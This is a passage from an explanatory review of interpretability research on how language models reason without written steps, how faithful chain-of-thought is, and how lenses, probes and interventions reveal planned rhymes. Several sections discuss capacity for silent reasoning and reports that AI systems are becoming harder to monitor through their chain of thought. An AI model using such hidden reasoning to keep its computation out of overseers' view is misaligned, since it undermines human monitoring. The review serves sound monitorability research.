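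The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table also depended on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after each question in the prompt. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions correctly. The filler contains nothing about the problem and the model doesn't choose it, so it can't contain hidden reasoning steps. It gives the model extra positions at which to compute. This suggests that silent reasoning in these models doesn't all happen at the final token.

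Another pair of tests suggests what makes a problem hard to solve without written steps. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death as a test question. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, and the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The network can look up both facts in parallel and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the total. A limit on depth would produce such a drop, though the two sets of questions did not use exactly the same facts.

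According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take the students about six minutes. The institute published the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Student solving times can't be converted into a number of dependent steps, so the result can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's hops.

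Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead on tests without written steps may come from its architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that the model is a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once. If so, withholding written steps restricts it less than it restricts a standard transformer, because the repeated passes give it extra depth.

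Reasoning without a chain of thought depends on more than architecture. At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that it also improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a lower value means better next-token prediction. draganover collects further evidence for the same relationship. This relationship fits the theoretical argument that next-token training can produce mechanisms for reasoning without written steps. But it doesn't show whether reasoning and fluent writing use the same representations, because better training could improve two separate mechanisms.

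### How much of the reasoning the written steps carry

A model that can reason without written steps may still compute an answer only as it writes them. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated when models compute their answers. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with three worked examples showing how to write each step. They then trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer to recover the variable's value from the activation. The probes' training and test problems had no sums in common, so the probes could not succeed by memorising sums.

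Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written steps, the best probe recovered A only 17.9% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random guess among ten digits. During the written steps, accuracy rose to 97.4%. For B, which takes only one addition, it rose from 50.5% to 100%. All nine models followed much the same pattern. They seem to have partly worked out B while reading the problem, but to have made little or no progress on A.

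Since probes can't show which information a model uses, Kudo and colleagues also replaced blocks of activations with those from a different problem, while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, this could change the final answer to the other problem's answer when the replaced activations were within the written steps, but it had little effect when they were within the problem statement. The comparison is not conclusive, because the text still contained "B = 5", so the model could have read the value there even if it had also worked it out earlier.

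The first value the model writes is a cleaner test, because no value for B has appeared anywhere before the 5 in "B = 5". Replacing the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement had almost no effect on this token, but replacing those at the model's restatement of the equation changed it. So Qwen2.5-7B apparently does the addition as it writes rather than retrieving a result it stored while reading. In other model families, the problem statement had a weak influence.

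Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation, at least in this controlled setting. That seems right for these problems, but the worked examples had prompted the models to write everything out. The finding shows that models postpone the computation when prompted to write out the steps, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have done it without writing them. Suppressing internal content during the same arithmetic, with and without written steps, can test whether writing makes that content less necessary.

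On other tasks, the written steps may contribute little to the answer. Kudo and colleagues discuss work by Kyle Cox, whose probe could already predict the model's final answer at the end of the prompt for some questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, including ones about sports. Cox's probe had trouble predicting the answer on a logical deduction task, as Kudo and colleagues' probe did on arithmetic. Kudo and colleagues also cite two groups that altered the written reasoning and found that the final answers did not depend on it enough to call it faithful. Models may rely on written steps mainly when they cannot easily reach the answer without them, but this is a guess, because these studies used different tasks and methods.

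### Several mechanisms for the same answer

Llama's success with Scala and its creator shows that a model can combine two facts it has never seen together, without writing the intermediate answer. As with the questions about France, Llama could do this with one shared representation of Scala or with a separate copy for each kind of question, and either would produce the same 20%.

A model may use several routes to an answer at once. Balesni and colleagues point to an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found genuine two-hop circuits operating alongside shortcuts. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the representation behind it is special to reasoning. A model that reads about Nadia's favourite language might represent Scala just because the next sentence is likely to mention it.

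## Reading hidden states with probes and lenses

Researchers can record a model's activations and try to interpret them to find out which representations the model uses to produce an answer. Some have measured how much information the activations carry about text the model has not yet written. Others have looked for ways to list the concepts an activation contains without choosing them in advance.

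### How far ahead activations carry information

Probes have a weakness beyond the one that Ma and Rui exposed. A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network represents. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues measured mutual information instead. This is the amount by which knowing one variable, A, reduces uncertainty about another, B:

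I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. If they are independent, every logarithm is log 1, so the result is 0.

The formula requires counting how often values occur together, and raw activations have too many components for that. So the researchers trained a compression network that replaces a block of activations with one of a fixed number of codes, from which a second network can roughly rebuild the block. One code summarised the model's activations from reading the prompt, in every layer but the last. Another summarised the last-layer activation from which the model chose a later token. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same comparison, so the figures show how information changes with distance but not the total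 amount.

They trained small models, each on a single task. One learned an artificial grammar, in which nearby tokens largely determine what can follow. The information its prompt activations carried about later choices fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens further on. In other models, which learned to find a path through a graph, the information did not fade this way. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt activations carried more information about the second node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may be working backwards from the goal, the method that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn on star graphs.

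The next-token model found 92% of these short paths, but only 60% of longer ones with four nodes between the start and the goal. In the researchers' example graph, two of the three branches from the start lead to the goal. If the other graphs are similar, a model that picked a branch at random and followed it would be right about 67% of the time, so only the result on short paths is good evidence of looking ahead. A model trained to predict several future tokens at once found 85% of the longer paths.

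Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. When the next-token model solved the puzzle, its prompt activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model did not write as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was 1.45. The researchers interpret this as awareness of alternative answers. It could also have a simpler explanation, because a network that marked every node connected to the goal would carry more information about the unused path than about the decoy without comparing the two correct paths.

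The difference between the grammar and graph results fits Ma and Rui's finding that probes could recover an upcoming rhyme but not ordinary text eight tokens ahead. But the results come from separate models that each learned only one kind of task, so they can't show whether a single model has different kinds of representation for routine text and planning. Mutual information also doesn't show that a model uses the information in its activations, and the result depends partly on what the compression network preserves.

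### Representations that change during a chain of thought

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, a large model that writes a long chain of thought before answering, on a harder planning task. The task, Mystery Blocksworld, is a version of Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives the actions unrelated names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the renamed version. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained in long reasoning, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

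The choice of names made a big difference. Across the 15 sets the researchers used, QwQ did worst, at 5%, with "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", which all describe gardening. The words' usual meanings seem to interfere most when they make sense together.

To track how the model learned the new meanings, the researchers averaged its activations at the tokens naming each action, at regular intervals along the chain of thought. They then subtracted the average over all actions, leaving a vector that represented how each action differed from the rest. If the model had worked out what "attack" does, its vector should come to resemble the one for "illuminate", which also means picking up, but in another set of names. Vectors for the same action did converge until about 7,000 tokens into the text, and those for different actions moved apart.

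The researchers then tested whether the refined vectors help. They took vectors from the 7,000-token point in solved puzzles and mixed them into new attempts between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

h′ = (2/3)h + (1/3)v

Here h is the activation at a token that names an action, and v is the refined vector for that action. The researchers rescaled the result to the original length of h so that no benefit could come from a larger activation. At layer 20, vectors averaged over all the sets of names raised accuracy by a mean of 1.8 percentage points, while random vectors lowered it by 0.4. The largest gain for any one set was 11 points, but that was the best result from four layers.

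This is thin evidence that the refinement improves problem-solving. Of eight combinations of layer and vector type, three passed a one-tailed test at the 5% level, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. In a smaller exploratory run, vectors assigned to the wrong actions also helped at some late layers. A further experiment gives the claim some support, because subtracting the refined vectors reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones did.

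The comparison with QwQ's base model bears more directly on the question of distinct representations. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the base model the text QwQ had written, its representations converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Training in long reasoning therefore seems to make the model write the text in which it refines its representations, without creating the ability to refine them. Next-token training could be expected to produce that ability, since predicting the next line of a puzzle transcript requires information about what "attack" does.

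### Three ways to turn an activation into words

All of these studies began with something specific to look for, such as a path or an action. A lens removes that requirement by turning any activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the network's own output step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The list shows what the model would predict if all the layers after ℓ added nothing. This works fairly well near the output, but earlier layers can encode the same concept in a different direction, and then the list is often gibberish. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

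The tuned lens corrects for this by training a translator for each layer. The translator multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. Training adjusts both so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what an activation does to the output. Suppose that researchers slightly change one component of the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last-layer activation at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the final activation changes with component j of the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average of many such matrices:

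J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E stands for the average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, the lens replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging is essential because it cancels most of the effects a direction has only in particular texts and leaves the general one. On the prompt about webs, a direction that stands for "spider" would make the model more likely to say "8". In other texts it would have other effects, but it would tend to make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, averaged over 1,000 unrelated text samples of 128 tokens each, though ten samples were enough for the J-lens to recover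 intermediates better than the other two lenses.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reproduces the spider example with Google's 34-layer open model Gemma-3-4B. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifted to anatomical words such as "legs". With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, and "spiders" also ranks first in a Qwen model.

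*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis that helps explain what the J-lens selects. It shows that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, J_ℓ would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the last-layer activation averaged over the current and later positions. Real activations are not Gaussian, so this holds only approximately. On this account, the J-lens still makes a kind of prediction, but about the text to come as a whole and not just the next token.

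*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens gives most weight to directions that grow from layer to layer and behave consistently across positions and contexts. It would therefore favour lasting features, such as a document's topic, over short-lived ones, such as the grammatical type of the current word, even if an activation held equal amounts of both. Some of the abstract character of J-lens readouts must therefore come from the lens itself.

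### The J-space and its layers

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The score for "spider" in the readout is, up to rescaling, the dot product of the activation with the J-lens vector for "spider".

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can be combined to produce any activation. Writing an activation as such a combination is therefore informative only if it takes just a few vectors, all with positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. The Anthropic researchers usually set k to 25 or less.

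Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace. If k were 1, it would consist of separate rays from zero, one for each token, and adding a point on the "spider" ray to a point on the "ant" ray would generally give a point on neither. With larger k, the rays become cones, but the sum of two points in the set can still fall outside it. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the set, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

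To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding them until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25 vectors. These accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and that variance is not a direct measure of information. Even the vector for a single concept lies mostly outside the J-space, with a median of only 6–7% of its variance inside. The researchers built each concept's vector by taking the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts.

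Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 tokens in the readout, even counting a word as present if it appeared at any of the middle layers. At a single layer, only one or two appeared. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including ones it had not read yet. The researchers conclude that many vectors together were representing the category.

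The J-lens gives meaningful readouts only in part of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, this part runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, and the Anthropic researchers call the layers in it the workspace layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise. In the workspace layers, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readout over several tokens. In later layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to write.

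These boundaries could be artefacts of the J-lens, since all the measurements behind them use it. The researchers therefore tested the lower boundary without it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's input vector with a weighted blend of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the weights changed. From around layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly at a threshold. This suggests that the model's processing does change around that depth, at least for country names.

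### Predicting the next token and recovering intermediates

The differences between the three lenses bear on whether intermediates are part of next-token prediction. The Anthropic researchers compared how well each lens matched the model's own next-token distribution at each layer. They also tested whether each lens could recover unspoken intermediates, using six sets of prompts whose intermediates they knew in advance, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They counted an intermediate as recovered if it appeared among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for a range of values of k.

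| Lens | How it treats the later layers | Match with the next token | Recovery of intermediates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ignores them | Second through most of the network | Second |
| Tuned lens | Replaces them with a map trained to match the final prediction | Best | Worst |
| J-lens | Replaces them with their average effect on present and future outputs | Worst through most of the network | Best |

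The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions. On one prompt, where the intermediate was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58.

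The tuned lens did worst on rhymes and word associations, where it recovered almost nothing. At the positions the researchers read in these prompts, the next token was a line break or a full stop, so a lens trained to predict the next token was unlikely to show anything else. Some of its success at prediction is also less impressive than it looks, because in the early layers its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the bias, which does not depend on the input.

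J-lens vectors also affect the model's output more than logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors do. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer changed the output distribution about twice as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the two older lenses as largely useless for intervention. That seems too strong, since removing their directions still had about half the effect.

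These results are evidence against the idea that the middle layers contain only improving guesses at the next word. A lens trained to find such guesses mostly misses "Mars", while one that predicts the next word badly ranks it at the top. The simpler logit lens also shows "Mars" before the last layers, so the finding does not depend on the Jacobian.

It is weaker evidence for two separate kinds of representation, because all three lenses read the same activation, and "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's list too, at a lower rank. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the J-space in the workspace layers, and that they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from one that drives the imminent output.

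Yan and colleagues tried to separate the J-lens's readings of the next token from its readings of intermediate concepts in the open model Qwen3-8B. They rebuilt the lens without each activation's effect on the output at its own position, expecting it to lose the next token and keep the intermediates. Instead, both readings weakened: a score for how early the lens settled on the next token fell from 0.94 to 0.63, and a score for how widely the intermediates appeared fell from 18.7 to 15.0. When they kept only the effects at the activation's own position, the score for intermediates was 17.1, so effects on later text were not the main source of those readings. The work covers one fairly small model and they describe it as unfinished, but it suggests that the paths through which a concept influences the next token overlap heavily with those that make it readable by the lens.

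### What a readout can miss

A J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. For "photosynthesis", it produced at best the fragment "phot", and "blackmail" appeared as "black". The Anthropic researchers tried to overcome this limit with a template lens, which builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words from the activations recorded just before the model would produce that word. The template lens did about equally well on intermediates of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes gave the answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) discusses the R-lens, another variant that changes how the sensitivities are calculated. It can make different words prominent, especially in early layers, but it uses the same vocabulary.

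A readout is also only a list of tokens, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. At some positions the top tokens make no sense to a human reader, and the Anthropic researchers have not measured how often this happens. They suggest the cause could be noise, concepts without single-token names, or real content that people fail to recognise.

The blank readouts in early layers are similarly ambiguous, because the model may not have formed the concepts yet or the lens may be unable to read them. Measurements by Yan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B suggest that the lens is at least partly responsible, because its linear approximation became less accurate the further a layer was from the output. A word's absence from a readout is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent the concept, which matters for any claim that the model writes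 fluently without it.

A word's presence in the J-lens readout is also limited evidence of what the model uses. The J-lens gives better evidence than a probe because it is based on the effects of activations, not just on correlations. But it averages those effects over other texts, so a concept can appear in the readout for a particular prompt without influencing the answer.

### Changing what the lens reads

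A swap tests for influence by exchanging the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for the source concept, such as "spider", and the target concept, such as "ant". The amounts of each in the activation h are

c = V†h

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, the matrix that finds the combination of the two vectors closest to h. The swap then produces

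h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two numbers in c.

A case with three dimensions shows how this works. Let the source vector be (1, 0, 0), the target vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation h = (2, 0.4, 3). Only the target vector has a second component, so 0.8 times its amount must equal 0.4, and the amount is 0.5. It contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the first component, which leaves 1.7 for the source. So c = (1.7, 0.5), and exchanging the amounts gives σ(c) = (0.5, 1.7). The new activation is

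h′ = 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.52, 1.36, 3)

The third component is still 3 because both vectors are zero there. The pseudoinverse matters because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of h with the source vector is 2, but 0.3 of that comes from the target vector. A method that moved 2 units from one vector to the other would count the overlap twice.

Anthropic's experiments usually apply the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, because later layers might otherwise restore the original concept. In smaller models this intervention can easily be too strong, and Neuronpedia had to select fewer layers to get the intended result.

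A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, such as the swap that changed "8" to "6" on the prompt about webs. If a swap fails, the model may not use the concept for that task, or it may use a representation that the single-token vector doesn't match, so the swap would leave most of that representation in place.

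## Changing a planned word before it is written

The last word of a rhyming couplet is constrained long before the model writes it. If the first line ends in "night", the second has to end in a word that rhymes with it. The words before the rhyme are still open, but they have to lead up to it. For example, a line that ends in "fight" needs someone to be fighting or preparing to fight. Because the rhyme always comes at the end of the line, researchers know in advance where to look for it.

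In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues distinguish forward planning (representing the goal) from backward planning (choosing earlier words to suit it). In their account, the goal can be just a property of the coming word, such as its sound. A model could also rhyme without either kind of planning, by picking a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) calls this improvisation.

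A finished couplet rarely shows whether the model planned the rhyme in advance. Researchers therefore change an activation before the model writes the rhyming word, then check whether that word changes and whether the words before it change to fit.

### The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. The sound of "it" at the end of the first line had helped activate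 these features.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line also dropped the word "like," which had led up to "rabbit." This is evidence of backward planning. The researchers could also inject a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting a "green" feature from another poem led Haiku to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

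Haiku can usually write towards a word that researchers place in its activations at the line break, but the 70% figure doesn't measure how often Haiku places one there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

The Haiku study also repeated the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". This affected the last word of the second line only when done at the line break. Later studies have had the most trouble reproducing this part of the result. It is also narrower than it may seem, because the intervention used features for whole words. The sound of the first line's last word could still matter at that word's own position, and Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku study did not analyse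 the activations there.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Anthropic's 2026 study of the J-space tested planning with a J-lens swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

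The change to the earlier word matters more than the change to the rhyme because it came before either "fight" or "light" was due. The representation of the rhyme therefore influenced the words leading up to it, as backward planning requires. If the swap had only made "light" more likely as the final word, "coming" could have stayed, since "the coming light" would also have been a good ending.

This evidence comes from a single couplet, however, and Neel Nanda, who worked on *What's the plan?*, failed to replicate the poetry result. The swap also covered every token position, so it can't show that the plan was stored at the line break. The word that changed comes immediately before the rhyme, so the experiment shows the planned rhyme influencing only the word directly before it, as "accountant" influences "an".

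Another, simpler explanation is that the vector for "light" directly raises the probability of "morning", because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested the equivalent possibility for articles in Qwen-3 models. They changed the features for planned words such as "accountant" while holding all other features fixed, so that only a direct effect on the output could remain. This made the effect on the choice of article much weaker, so most of the influence had passed through other features, including ones that promote "an". The couplet result alone can't show whether the vector for "light" led to "morning" in a similar way.

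### Where open models keep the rhyme

Anyone can inspect and alter the activations of an open model, so researchers have been able to test the line break much more widely. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, from one rhyme to another. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at a chosen layer and position. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added a multiple of the difference between two averages:

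h′ = h + 1.5 · (m_ight − m_ing)

Here h is the activation for a new line ending in "-ing", and m_ight and m_ing are the average activations for the two sounds. Each intervention changed the activation at only one token in the prompt. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

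Ma and Rui saw much the same pattern when they replaced activations instead of adding to them. Their probes had earlier detected the rhyme at the line break even in models that did not use it there. The table shows what happened when they replaced the activations at one position, in every layer at once, with activations from a prompt that had a different rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
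|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's activation redirects the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30 that stops working, and replacing the line break's activation starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which are units that bring in information from other positions. When they replaced only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of completions took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best single layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but steering vectors computed from far more data showed the same shift.

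Even Gemma-3-27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the last word. Blocking both seriously impaired its performance. Ma and Rui's result is therefore best understood as showing which position the model normally uses, not one it requires.

A successful change at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than one at the line break. In the early layers, the activation at "fright" encodes little beyond "fright", so replacing it with the activation at "fear" is much like editing the prompt. Four of the five successful replacements that Ma and Rui give as examples were in the first three layers. A model that improvised its rhymes would also have to use that last word, so it would respond to the change in the same way. Evidence that these models plan has to come from the words before the rhyme.

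Jacopin repeated the Haiku intervention on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using several publicly available transcoders. In most tests, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect was largest at the last token of the prompt. However, random features also had their largest effect there. Moving an intervention from token to token can therefore find the position with the most direct route to the output, which isn't necessarily where the model selects a rhyme. This objection only slightly weakens the Haiku result, because the line break is several tokens away from the rhyme.

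Jacopin then injected a rhyming word at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin had chosen features that promote particular words, which may have been the wrong ones to test because they may only affect imminent output. To avoid that problem, Jacopin finally replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. This fits Ma and Rui's results for small models. Jacopin describes it as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not a refutation.

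In stories, as in poetry, probes can sometimes predict a later word from activations that have little effect on it when replaced. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. In some models, probes on the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four animals would appear. The researchers then replaced that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually didn't change. The models may have been using information at earlier tokens, or they may not have chosen an animal yet. A typical continuation mentioned "a small, curious fox", and a model could write those adjectives before choosing an animal because they fit almost any.

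### Whether the rhyme shapes the rest of the line

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by giving each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and having it supply a new final word. Only the remaining words of the second line could indicate the original rhyme. All 23 models chose a word with that rhyme more often than chance. The subject of the poem might explain some of this, since a first line about birds could lead to both "wing" and "sing". But the test also worked on steered lines, where steering had changed the target rhyme but not the subject. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

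Two attention heads account for much of this effect in Gemma2 9B. Throughout the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In four couplets, replacing these heads' outputs with those from a steered run reproduced 59–93% of the shift towards the steered wording. The heads mostly affected the output near the end of the line, which suggests that the rhyme begins to shape the wording fairly late.

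Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers weakened the features for the first line's rhyme sound and strengthened those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so forward planning had some effect. The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether those changes helped, the researchers removed the final word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete each one with the steering still on. The new rhyme was equally likely in both cases, so the changed words had not helped produce it.

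These results seem to conflict, since the 23 models included Qwen3 models of the same sizes, but this is probably because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which may have pushed the model so strongly towards the new rhyme that it hid a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both influences. Qwen3 may therefore prepare for its rhymes a little, perhaps only in the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features for specific rhyme words that were active just before a set phrase. In a plain children's story, strengthening the features for "night" turned "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of such attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence that led up to it.

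Plans that span only a few words are easier to detect. Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question from one answer towards another, such as from "elephant" to "whale". In all 23 models, this also shifted the article from "an" towards "a". They then asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left when four of seven are lost, and began its answer with "Now there". The model would normally continue with "are 3". Steering it towards 1 produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The verb "is" could itself have caused the wrong number, but when the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". This is good evidence that the steering changed a representation of the answer, which in turn influenced the verb. Such a large effect was unusual, however, and across the test questions steering changed the number in no more than 9% of cases.

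Hanna and Ameisen found that some small Qwen-3 models could do the subtraction but did not reliably use the answer to choose "is", so they produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog". With articles, the two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. When they wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activity of their features for the planned word by five often corrected the mistake. These two models had at least part of the mechanism, but it was too weak to make them choose "an" over the more common "a".

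### Why the results differ between models

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Within a family, larger models generally rhyme better, respond more to steering and have more rhyme information at the line break. But size can't explain which models use that information, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not.

Training probably matters too, though nobody has identified the relevant difference. Instruction-tuned models generally did better than base models in Maar and colleagues' tests, but the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, so a model can use that position without instruction tuning. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Gemma models split a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. However, the smaller Gemma-3 models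 also split them and don't use the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing puts little pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

Where a model stores rhyme information may matter less than the early focus on it suggested. Because a model can attend to the first line's rhyme word, two models could plan equally well and keep the information in different places. If so, a failed intervention at the line break is evidence against storage at that position but not against planning in general.

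Another difference is that the Haiku and Sonnet interventions targeted particular words, while most of the work on open models targeted a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could change the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering between sounds was much more effective. These models may therefore carry forward the sound and choose the word later. A planned word such as "rabbit" gives a model a meaning to build the line toward, while a sound such as "-ight" gives it much less to prepare for. This could help explain why backward planning looks clearer in Haiku than in Qwen-3, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

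### From one word to many steps

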